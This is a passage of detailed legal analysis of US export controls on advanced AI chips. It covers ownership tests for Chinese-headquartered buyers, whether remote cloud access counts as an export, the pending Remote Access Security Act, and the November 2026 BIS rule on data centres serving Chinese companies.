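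"Parent" has a similar problem, since it may mean a company that owns most of the shares or one that controls the board, though these are usually the same company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace ultimate beneficial ownership, which means following any chain of holding companies to the people or companies who ultimately own the customer. This is prudent, but it doesn't establish how large a stake makes an owner a parent.

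A 50% ownership test uses a numerical threshold, while the headquarters rule depends on how the word "headquarters" is interpreted. BIS adopted such a test in September 2025, in what exporters call the affiliates rule. It applies to foreign companies owned by parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of organisations with military ties. If listed parties own at least half of a company, exporters must treat it as if it were listed itself, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

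According to the company research firm Kharon, indirect ownership counts as well as direct ownership, and the stakes of several listed parties are added together. If one Entity List company owns 30% of a Thai data centre business and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the restrictions apply, although neither shareholder has a majority.

The restrictions are not automatic when listed parties own less than 50% of a company. However, a significant minority stake or shared leadership is still a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to investigate before it ships. A holding the size of Inspur's one-third share in Aivres' parent would probably be a red flag. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains that an exporter who knows a listed party owns part of a company, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question or apply for a licence.

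The affiliates rule was in effect for only about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in effect as of early December 2026. During the suspension, the lists apply only to the entities and addresses on them, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. The Treasury Department's older 50% rule, which concerns financial sanctions, is separate.

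Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would not replace the headquarters rule, because most Chinese companies are not on any list. The headquarters rule covers all of them, including a Shanghai games studio with no military connection, but only for advanced chips. The affiliates rule covers far fewer owners but restricts their affiliates' access to many other goods. BIS could borrow its method of counting ownership.

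### Five hard cases

The table applies three tests to companies outside China that want to buy advanced chips. The last column is hypothetical. It adds up the stakes held by all companies headquartered in China, whereas the affiliates rule would count only stakes held by listed parties.

| Case | Is its own headquarters in China? | Does it have a Chinese ultimate parent? | Would a 50% test catch it? |
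|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company owns 40% and controls the board | No | Yes, if control makes a parent | No |
| Equal joint venture of a Chinese and a local company | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Chinese founder moves the headquarters to Singapore | No, if the move is real | Only if a Chinese company stays at the top | Only if Chinese companies keep half the shares |
| Spun-off firm with Chinese customers and lenders | No | No | No |
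| Chinese company's subsidiary leases chips and later buys them | No | Yes | Yes, if the Chinese company owns at least half of the subsidiary |

**A 40% stake with board control.** Suppose a Chinese internet company owns 40% of a Malaysian data centre company whose managers work in Kuala Lumpur, and hundreds of small investors hold the rest. A shareholders' agreement lets the Chinese company appoint four of the seven directors. It can therefore set the strategy, replace the chief executive and approve chip purchases, as a parent company would, even though it does not own a majority.

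A 50% test misses this company, and lawyers can design many others like it. The headquarters rule covers it if "parent" includes a company that controls the board. That seems the better reading, because BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from buying through businesses they direct. In the November 2026 rule, BIS tells exporters and data centres to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" in their customers, but that phrase describes what they have to investigate and does not define a parent. A careful exporter would apply for a licence here. It would also have to ask for the shareholders' agreement, because a share register shows only the 40% stake.

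Suppose a Chinese company and an Indonesian telecommunications company each own half of a joint venture in Jakarta and have equal numbers of directors on its board. A 50% test counts the venture as Chinese, since owning half is enough. Under the headquarters rule, the answer depends on whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent.

Baker McKenzie notes that exporters have been asking this since 2023 and that the guidance may have prolonged the debate. In it, BIS referred to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in the countries concerned, which could mean that one entity can have several. The plural is weak evidence, because a sentence about several entities would naturally mention several parents. The original wording, "whose ultimate parent company is", fits a single parent better. But if an entity can have only one ultimate parent, an equal joint venture either has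 none or has one chosen arbitrarily, and a Chinese company could avoid the rule by finding a partner to own the other half.

BIS could settle this case and the previous one by defining a parent as any company that owns at least half of the shares or can appoint most of the board. It should add Chinese companies' stakes together. Otherwise, three Chinese companies could each take 20% and leave a local partner with the largest single stake. This would give exporters more work, but they are already strictly liable if they misjudge whether a company counts as Chinese.

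**A founder who moves to Singapore.** An AI start-up from Hangzhou sets up a holding company in Singapore to own the group, and moves its executives to Singapore. The founder, a Chinese citizen, keeps 60% of the shares in his own name.

If the executives do run the company from Singapore, its headquarters is no longer in China. It has no Chinese parent either, because the rule covers only parent companies and the founder is a person. His citizenship is irrelevant under this wording. A 50% test would cover the start-up only if the test counted individual owners as well as companies. If he held the shares through a company run from Hangzhou, that company would be the ultimate parent and the licence requirement would apply.

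A company that moves its headquarters out of China only on paper should still count as headquartered there, for example if its managers stay in Hangzhou and the new office has just a receptionist and a letterbox. But exporters will find it hard to tell where a company is really headquartered, because BIS has not explained whether it looks at where executives live, where the board meets or where most of the staff work.

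Since November 2026 Singapore has been a poor choice for this purpose. Advanced chips going there need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so BIS can review the start-up in any case. Delivery to Japan would avoid that requirement, and the start-up's history would matter only if its headquarters was still in China.

A Chinese company sells its overseas cloud business to investors in Singapore. The new owners hold all the shares and appoint the board. The business still earns 80% of its revenue from its former parent, and a Chinese bank financed most of its servers.

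A company abroad that has Chinese customers and a loan from a Chinese bank meets none of the three tests. Customers are not parents, however much they buy, and the bank owns no part of the company as long as the company keeps up its repayments. The bank may still have considerable practical influence, for instance if it has to approve large purchases or can demand early repayment. If the company defaulted and the bank took over its shares, the company would then have a Chinese parent, and its next order of chips would need a licence.

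The purpose of the purchase may matter more here than who owns the buyer. The headquarters rule covers chips "for" a Chinese company as well as chips sent to one. If the former parent signs a contract for 5,000 chips and the spun-off firm then orders exactly 5,000, BIS could argue that the chips were for the former parent. Lawyers could dispute this, as they could in the case of Indosat and INF Tech. The November 2026 rule applies to such a customer more directly, because it covers computing power supplied to a Chinese company no matter who owns the data centre.

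A Malaysian company might buy a hundred racks of AI chips and lease them for three years to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, with the subsidiary owning them after the last payment. It would be easy to establish that the subsidiary has a Chinese parent, but hard to say when the subsidiary receives the chips.

If the racks go straight into the subsidiary's own data hall, the subsidiary has custody from the first day, even if the contract is called a lease. Greenberg Traurig lists temporary custodians and lessees among the people whose nationality can affect whether a licence is required. If the Malaysian company keeps and runs the racks, the subsidiary can at first only use them remotely. But if the contract obliges the subsidiary to buy them, the chips are already destined for a Chinese-owned company when they leave the factory, and the supplier should have a licence before shipping.

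An option to buy is less certain, since the subsidiary may never use it. If the subsidiary becomes the chips' end user only when it uses the option, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a licence at that time. BIS could refuse, so the parties would be wise to make the option conditional on its approval. Without an option, the Malaysian company keeps the racks after the three years, and the headquarters rule may never have applied, even if the subsidiary's programs ran on every chip throughout.

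## Whether remote use is an export in law

Under the EAR, exports and reexports are chiefly shipments or transmissions across a border. Remote use of chips does not fit easily into this definition. When a researcher in Shenzhen logs in to a server in Johor, programs and data travel to the server and results come back, but the chips stay in Johor.

The statute behind the EAR has the same limit. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology, a power he has delegated to BIS. BIS can therefore require a licence for remote access only if renting out chips involves one of these three events, or if Congress adds a fourth.

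### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company that asks how the rules apply to particular facts. In October 2008 a company asked about selling "computational capacity", on which customers could store data or run programs. The company said it could not see what they ran. BIS replied in January 2009 that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

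BIS attached some limits. A provider exports controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using its service, when it sends them to a customer. A separate control, § 744.6, covers Americans' activities rather than the items they ship. It required an American provider to get a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

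The opinion also covered the results customers produce on rented machines. BIS reasoned that a foreign user who downloads results is the one who benefits from sending them abroad, so the provider is normally not the exporter. Oddly, the user could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. For an AI developer, those results would now include the weights of a finished model.

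In 2011 BIS extended this reasoning to the provider's own staff. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS concluded that a provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT employees who can see the technology that customers keep on its network, because the provider does not export that technology.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. The agency reasoned that a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so technology may leave the country but the software does not. It reached the same conclusion even for certain encryption software used by foreign governments.

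These opinions were important partly because there was little other guidance. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS was then the only major US export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing. Latham & Watkins cautions that the opinions depend on their specific facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. The company that wrote in 2008 was not describing anything like Tencent's five-year lease of 100,000 chips. But BIS's reasoning, that renting out a processor ships nothing to the customer, applies to any number of processors.

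The EAR do treat access as an export in one situation. Since 2016 a company has been able to store controlled technology on foreign servers without exporting it, provided that the data is encrypted end to end and some other conditions are met. The export takes place when the company gives somebody abroad the password or decryption key. This works for technology because a person who can open a technical drawing can keep a copy of it, whereas a password to an H100 doesn't give a person the chip itself.

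### Attaching conditions to the hardware

BIS can regulate remote use without changing the definition of export by controlling the delivery of chips to the data centre, which is clearly an export. An end-use control can restrict that delivery if the chips will be rented to certain customers or used for certain purposes. The November 2026 rule does this in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24.

US export rules restricted remote as well as physical access to some computers before the dispute about AI chips. The 2009 opinion discussed License Exception APP, which let companies export some computers without applying for a licence. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not have access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS confirmed that this condition still applied to a computer even if its owner used it for a service outside the EAR.

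BIS then exempted clouds from the condition when a customer's work moved among many machines and nobody could tell which one it was using. That reason was practical, and it doesn't fit the largest rentals today. INF Tech, for example, had access to 32 particular racks in Jakarta. An operator that buys hardware for one customer can hardly claim not to know which machines that customer is using.

An end-use control on shipments, however, can miss customers who sign up after the chips have shipped. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 chips in January, when all its customers are Australian, and signs a contract with a Shenzhen company in June. The exporter had no reason to apply for a licence in January. If BIS could act only at the time of shipment, operators would learn to buy first and look for Chinese customers later.

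To cover the June contract, BIS has to argue that taking on the new customer is an in-country transfer. The definition supports that argument because it refers to a change in "end use or end user" and doesn't require selling or moving the chips. A company that decides what 5,000 chips do for three years is their user in the ordinary sense of the word.

The regulations define an end user more narrowly, as a person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and the Shenzhen company does not receive any item. The change also has to occur within one foreign country, and a contract between parties in Malaysia and China fits that requirement poorly. Operators can cite the 2009 opinion as well, in which BIS said that the service itself was not subject to the EAR.

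BIS has a stronger argument based on "end use". The Malaysian operator remains the end user, because it received the servers and runs them, but the servers' purpose has changed from serving Australian firms to training a Chinese company's models. A change in end use doesn't require anyone to receive anything. The argument is hard to limit, though, because if every new customer changed the end use, a large cloud provider might make thousands of in-country transfers a day, including transfers of chips rented for an hour.

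The argument is therefore reasonably strong for a long contract that takes up most of a data centre, but weak for a small share of a general cloud. BIS needs a minimum size to make the argument workable, and the November 2026 rule provides one by covering only "significant" computing power. Even so, an operator would have grounds to challenge BIS, and Morrison Foerster has already called the agency's position on earlier deployments contestable.

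This approach has the advantage of speed. BIS explained in the Federal Register that its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips needed no advance notice or public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from both requirements. The rule took effect the day it was published, and BIS could withdraw a condition on remote access just as quickly.

### What BIS tried before November 2026

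The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed rented chips partly by controlling the models that customers trained on them. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. A foreign company that trained such a model on chips in Virginia could have needed a licence to take the weights home, even though it needed none to rent the chips. This would have narrowed the gap that the 2009 opinion left in the controls on a customer's results.

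When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it also issued guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models. It warned that a licence might be needed if someone knew that a model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that the work was for a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The warning covered new shipments to cloud providers abroad and in-country transfers of chips they already held, so BIS was using the transfer argument well before the November 2026 rule.

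That guidance had little effect on ordinary commercial rentals. It did not cover a Chinese company training a shopping assistant, or a provider with no reason to suspect a military purpose. The same model can summarise shipping records for a retailer or an intelligence service, so a provider would rarely know enough for the licence requirement to apply.

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips contains the most detailed conditions on remote users that BIS had written by then. An exporter that wants case-by-case review of a shipment to China must certify that no military or Entity List party will get remote access to the chips, and must describe how the buyer checks its customers. If the buyer rents out raw computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, headquartered or have an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Macau,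 Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

The conditions also apply to models after they are trained. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips, even indirectly. A Chinese cloud company could therefore break its undertakings by letting a military institute use a finished model, even if the institute never used the chips themselves.

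BIS could impose these conditions because the exporter needed a licence anyway and had to accept them to get it. As a result, for most of 2026, a Beijing start-up that rented H200s inside China appeared on a list sent to BIS, while one that rented faster chips in Osaka did not. The conditions may also be hard to enforce. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the H200 requirements remain difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

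### Chips that never leave the United States

Conditions on shipments do not help with chips that an American manufacturer sells to a data centre in Virginia. The sale is not an export, and it is not an in-country transfer either, because that term covers only changes within a foreign country. If the same chips went to Osaka, BIS could ask whom the buyer intended to serve, but the Virginia sale involves no export or transfer to which it could attach that question.

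The deemed-export rule, which does apply inside the United States, doesn't fill the gap, because a chip is neither technology nor source code.

The buyer's ownership makes no difference to the sale. Asia Times quotes a Chinese financial columnist as saying that Aivres, the California server maker partly owned by Inspur, had been buying Blackwell chips legally as an American company. It also cites a New York Times investigation that found Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Those exports were subject to the EAR when they left California. If Aivres had kept the servers there and rented them to ByteDance, the chips would never have gone through the licensing system.

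Some restrictions still apply to an American provider. The control on Americans' activities covers weapons work wherever the chips are, and Treasury sanctions may prohibit services to particular customers. Both are much narrower than a general licence requirement for Chinese companies.

The gap matters more now that BIS requires licences for large rentals abroad, because a Chinese company that loses its data centre in Malaysia has a reason to look for one in Virginia. On 8 December 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a data centre's location "should not determine whether safeguards on advanced American technology apply", according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026).

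Cotton's principle is right if the concern is what customers do with the chips. A model trained in Virginia is as useful to the Chinese military as one trained in Johor. The US government can monitor a data centre more easily at home than abroad, but monitoring does not give it the power to refuse access.

### Making remote access a controlled event

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the transactions that BIS may control. BIS could then control rentals without having to find a shipment or transfer in each one, including rentals of chips located in the United States.

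The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has had a separate version, S. 3519, since December 2025, sponsored by Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

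The House and Senate texts differ considerably in scope. The table relies on Latham & Watkins for the House text. For the Senate text, it relies on a summary from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) and on *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| | House text, H.R. 2683 | Senate text, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Everything subject to the EAR, including goods on no control list | Items on the Commerce Control List |
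| Services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | Infrastructure as a Service only |
| Persons | Any foreign person | Governments, entities and persons tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Risk | Commerce must determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy | Commerce can require a licence if it determines that the access endangers national security |

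The House definition is very broad. A German engineer who opens an American design program on a server in Ohio is a foreign person using an item subject to the EAR over a network. Only the requirement for a finding of serious risk keeps this use out of the definition. The Senate text would exclude him for three separate reasons: he is German, he is using finished software, and he may not be using anything on the control list.

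Some of the House wording is also hard to apply. It covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but grammatically these words describe the foreign person's access, and a customer that rents chips always does so on purpose. The provider needs to know how much it must find out to avoid being negligent.

The definition also requires access from "a location other than where the item is physically located". A developer who logs in from Shenzhen to a server in Johor clearly meets this test. Some Chinese developers have instead flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives. A developer who does this might meet the test from a hotel across the road but not from a desk inside the data centre. BIS would have to say whether "location" means a building, a city or a country. It could also cover developers who travel to the chips by placing an end-use control on the chips.

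As IAPS describes the Senate text, a "foreign person of concern" is a government of one of the listed countries, an entity located or headquartered there, or a person subject to its jurisdiction. The headquarters rule also names companies whose ultimate parent is in such a country. Without that wording, the Senate text might not cover a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that has its own managers, unless BIS treated the subsidiary as subject to Chinese jurisdiction. Adding the words "ultimate parent" would remove the doubt, but the problems with that term would remain.

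Neither version would by itself stop a rental. According to Latham & Watkins, the House bill leaves BIS to decide which items to cover, which users need a licence and how to review applications. A June coalition letter published by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) describes the Act more strongly, as restricting Chinese-affiliated entities' remote access and requiring American providers to check their customers. The House text would let BIS write such rules, but an administration that preferred to allow the rentals could leave the power unused.

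### Platforms, chatbots and the letter to Anthropic

IAPS thinks the Senate text covers too few services. The text covers Infrastructure as a Service, such as renting bare machines to train a model. A company could avoid a licence requirement limited to bare machines by training the same model on the same chips through a managed platform.

The brief therefore recommends adding Platform as a Service, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List. Adding these services is sensible for training, because a customer who trains a model on a managed platform gets much the same benefit as one who rents the servers, and the provider is, if anything, better able to see what the customer is doing.

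"Operate" is harder to apply. A company that uploads its own model to a platform and runs it there clearly operates it. It is less clear whether a company does so when it sends a million questions to a ready-made model the platform offers. That is close to using a chatbot, and the brief elsewhere treats access to finished models as a separate decision for Congress.

The House seems to have made that decision already in its text, since IAPS reads the definition as covering Software as a Service. A person who uses an American chatbot from abroad remotely accesses both the chip that computes the answer and the model. If BIS can license remote access to anything subject to the EAR, it could restrict either of them. BIS could then use a bill that Congress wrote about rented chips as the legal basis for deciding which foreigners may use American AI models.

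This possibility is realistic, because the Commerce Department has already tried to restrict models under its existing powers. The Secretary of Commerce sent the American AI company Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular item. According to IAPS, the letter required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. It relied on controls against military-intelligence uses and users, and no entry in the control list defined which models, or which part of a model, the letter covered.

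The letter's wording concerned sending or taking a model out of the United States "in any manner". Anthropic shut off access to the models in its applications, so it evidently took the letter to cover people who only typed questions. IAPS doubts that this reading is consistent with BIS's current authority, with good reason. BIS concluded in the 2014 opinion that someone who uses cloud software without downloading it does not receive an export of that software, and a chatbot's user does not receive the model's weights either.

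One could conclude from the letter that Congress should keep software services out of the Act. IAPS argues that the letter also supports including them, because if the government is going to restrict access to models, a statute that defines what BIS may do would be better than stretching rules about military intelligence. In its brief, IAPS warns Congress to be careful about the limits of such a power.

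Both points have force, but neither requires the House text, which would give BIS the power without the limits. The Senate text with platforms added would deal with rented chips now and leave models for a separate debate, in which Congress could decide what harm it wants to prevent and which models could cause it. Rented computing power is a poor guide to which models those are, since a small company's harmless chatbot may run on the same chips as a frontier model.

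### Objections from the cloud business

Much of the case against the bill is about cost and uncertainty. Scott Wise, a partner at Crowell & Moring, expects it could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, because for nearly twenty years they have relied on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. Their customer checks, contracts and sales systems are all based on that understanding.

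Licensing access also differs from licensing shipments. An exporter can check a buyer once, before shipping the goods, but a cloud provider's customers come and go, change owners and rent more capacity than they first asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology describes licensing access as a move from blocking particular shipments to managing the build-up and use of computing power over time, and expects it to require more extensive customer checks.

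Latham & Watkins warns that customers might temporarily lose cloud resources while BIS considers a licence application, and advises them to plan for this. A company waiting for new servers can keep using its old ones, but one locked out by its cloud provider may lose access to its own data and an unfinished training run on the same day.

In their public replies, the sponsors mostly defend the bill on principle. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argues that it makes cloud computing subject to export law "just like physical chips". Wyden says foreign countries should not be able to get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". These arguments give supporters a reason to accept the bill's costs, but they don't show that the costs are small.

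McCormick also argues that, under current law, companies can train AI models on advanced chips under US jurisdiction and BIS "has no authority to require a license". This claim matched the agency's published opinions when he introduced the Senate bill in December 2025. It is now too broad, because under the November 2026 rule BIS requires licences for chips based on who will use them remotely. The claim still holds for chips in the United States, and it may hold for some chips that were already abroad if the in-country transfer argument fails.

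The cost objection is a good reason to prefer the narrower Senate version, but a weaker reason to oppose the bill altogether. Under the Senate version, a provider would need to identify customers who rent raw computing power and come from a handful of countries. Larger providers abroad already have to do something similar under the November 2026 rule. The House version could in principle cover every foreign customer of every American online service, and its supporters are asking the companies that run those services to trust that BIS will not use most of the power the bill gives it.

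### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by early December 2026. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year and to which legislators therefore attach unrelated measures. FDD Action asked for this in a coalition letter in June.

Three other chip bills did better. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news report on the senator's website, named the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act as likely additions to the Senate's defence bill. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the text included all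 three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

Neither report named the Remote Access Security Act, so the defence bill probably does not include it as a separate measure, though the bill may include some of the Act's substance. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language backed by McCormick. The article appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology site, four days before the negotiated text was released. The Business Times describes the AI Overwatch Act only as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern.

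Faisal's claim is plausible, given McCormick's part in the Senate bill, but it offers too little to settle the question. If it is correct, the reference to overseas data centres matters, because a provision limited to those would give the November 2026 rule a firmer legal basis but still not cover the chips in Virginia.

Moolenaar has also backed another approach, the Cloud Security Act, which he and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced on 26 June 2026. The Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes the bill as a response to adversaries who rent restricted chips from American cloud providers. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would give providers tools to flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse.

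On that description, the Cloud Security Act would give the government more information without changing what counts as an export. If a provider in Virginia reported that a customer seemed to be training a model for a Chinese military institute, the government might be able to act under its weapons or sanctions rules. If the customer was just a large Chinese internet company, BIS would learn about the rental but would still have no licence application to refuse.

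## What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, while the bills were still in Congress, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and public comment. Because it is an "interim final rule", it binds companies while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still revise it.

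The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, directed and wrote the rule, according to a press release from BIS (2026). This is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The change could matter in practice because companies normally ask BIS what a rule means, and its staff will now be interpreting other officials' wording.

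### What triggers the licence requirement

The central provision, § 744.24, is a new end-use control on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips and of servers containing them. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as those in entries 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. The only part of 3A090 left out is high-bandwidth memory, which chipmakers mount next to a processor and which a data centre cannot use by itself.

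A company needs a licence for such a transaction if it has "knowledge" that the items will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a lot of computing power. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it can cover a data centre in Johor or Osaka, although Johnson describes it as adding restrictions on data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on what that company knows when it exports, reexports or transfers the items. Suppose a Californian server maker sells chips to a Japanese distributor, which sells them to a Japanese operator. If the operator has told only the distributor about its Chinese customer, the distributor needs a licence and the server maker may not need one. But "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a server maker would struggle to claim ignorance if it shipped to an operator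 whose only announced customer was in Shenzhen.

BIS applies the control to data centres that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a company. Access is direct when the customer rents from the operator and logs in, and indirect when the customer rents through a reseller. The word "for" appears to extend the control to computing power used on behalf of a company that never logs in, as when a Malaysian software firm rents chips to train a model for a company in Hangzhou.

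The rule covers the same companies as the headquarters rule. The requirement applies when a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplies such companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 of the faster H100s.

Above that level, the wording seems to cover the whole data centre. BIS requires a licence for items "destined for use in data centers" that will supply Chinese companies, and does not limit this to the chips those companies will use. An operator with one large Chinese tenant may therefore need a licence for chips it is buying for an Australian bank, if they are going into the same building. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

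### How BIS will review applications

BIS will review applications case by case, so it can approve a rental with conditions. It could, for example, allow a Chinese car maker to train driving software but require the operator to report any change in the workload. It could also refuse nearly every application without amending the rule.

A case-by-case policy makes large contracts hard for operators to plan. Tencent and Oracle agreed on their five-year lease about a month before the rule appeared. BIS could approve, refuse or reduce the lease, and the two companies have little basis for predicting which.

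### Why foreign-made servers are covered

If a server maker in Taiwan installs Nvidia chips made there and ships the finished machine straight to Malaysia, the EAR still apply through the direct-product rules. The AI Diffusion Rule extended those rules to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). BIS has since rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept this worldwide scope.

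The EAR's *de minimis* provisions were another possible exemption. They can exclude a foreign-made product from the regulations if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25%. For example, a $100 million prefabricated data centre built by a Korean company with $20 million of American-origin chips might have been outside the EAR, because the chips made up only 20% of its value.

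The new rule prevents this. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because the control still applies to American-origin chips once they are part of a foreign product. A company that reexports or transfers the product cannot rely on the *de minimis* provisions if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of an end use that § 744.24 restricts.

### Customers who arrive after the chips

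The rule also covers an operator that buys its chips first and signs up Chinese customers later. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer then has to obtain the licence.

Morrison Foerster describes the provision as covering a change from a permitted end use to supplying Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold. BIS is therefore relying mainly on the change of end use, the stronger of its two arguments for treating a new rental as an in-country transfer.

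The provision should also apply when an existing customer's rentals grow past the threshold. A Chinese start-up that rents 500 H100s is below it, so the operator needs no licence under § 744.24. If the start-up asks for 300 more, the operator would need a licence before agreeing, even though the type of work has not changed. Operators will have to check the customer's total each time a contract expands, and the total for all their Chinese-headquartered customers if BIS reads the threshold as a combined limit.

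### Ninety days for existing services

Under § 744.24(b)(3), data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue the service. A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day grace period.

For existing services, it is hard to identify the transaction that BIS is licensing. If a Japanese operator has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025, nobody exported or transferred anything on 19 November 2026, and the end use stayed the same. This may be why BIS warns only that operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", rather than calling the continued service a violation.

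That warning still matters to an operator that wants to grow, because its next shipment of chips to the same data centre needs a licence under § 744.24 anyway, and BIS could refuse it. An operator that has all the chips it wants has less to lose. It could finish a three-year contract on its existing servers without buying anything more from American suppliers, though it might have trouble with repairs and BIS could add it to the Entity List.

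The comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

### Were earlier rentals lawful?

The rule has reopened an argument about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions on this point "contestable". In explaining the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and notes that a licence is already required for chips "for" companies headquartered in China.

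BIS's best argument against some earlier deals rests on the word "for". Indosat ordered its 32 racks after INF Tech had signed a contract, so BIS could argue that the racks were for a Chinese company from the start. The supplier would then have needed a licence under the headquarters rule, even though INF never received a chip.

In reply, lawyers can cite BIS's earlier opinions. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that, before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. On this view, BIS has narrowed an exemption that companies were entitled to use.

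The new rule is also a reason to doubt the broad reading of "for". If renting out a purpose-bought rack already counted as supplying a Chinese company, the headquarters rule would have required a licence even for a single chip. BIS would have had little reason to write a milder control on the same transaction, with a threshold and case-by-case review. BIS also asked for comments in October 2023 on whether to regulate remote access, which suggests it did not think it was already doing so.

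The lawyers therefore have the much stronger argument about general clouds, where nobody knew at the time of shipment which customer would use a given chip. Their argument is more doubtful for chips bought for one named Chinese tenant, because neither the 2009 nor the 2014 opinion concerned a supplier that knew of such a tenant when it shipped the hardware.

The dispute affects what operators do before February. An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about its Chinese customer, and may have to explain when the contract began and why it bought the chips. If BIS thinks the original sale was unlawful, the application could be evidence against the supplier and perhaps the operator. The May 2026 concession for bona fide operators gives them limited assurance because BIS did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

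### The exemption for recommender systems

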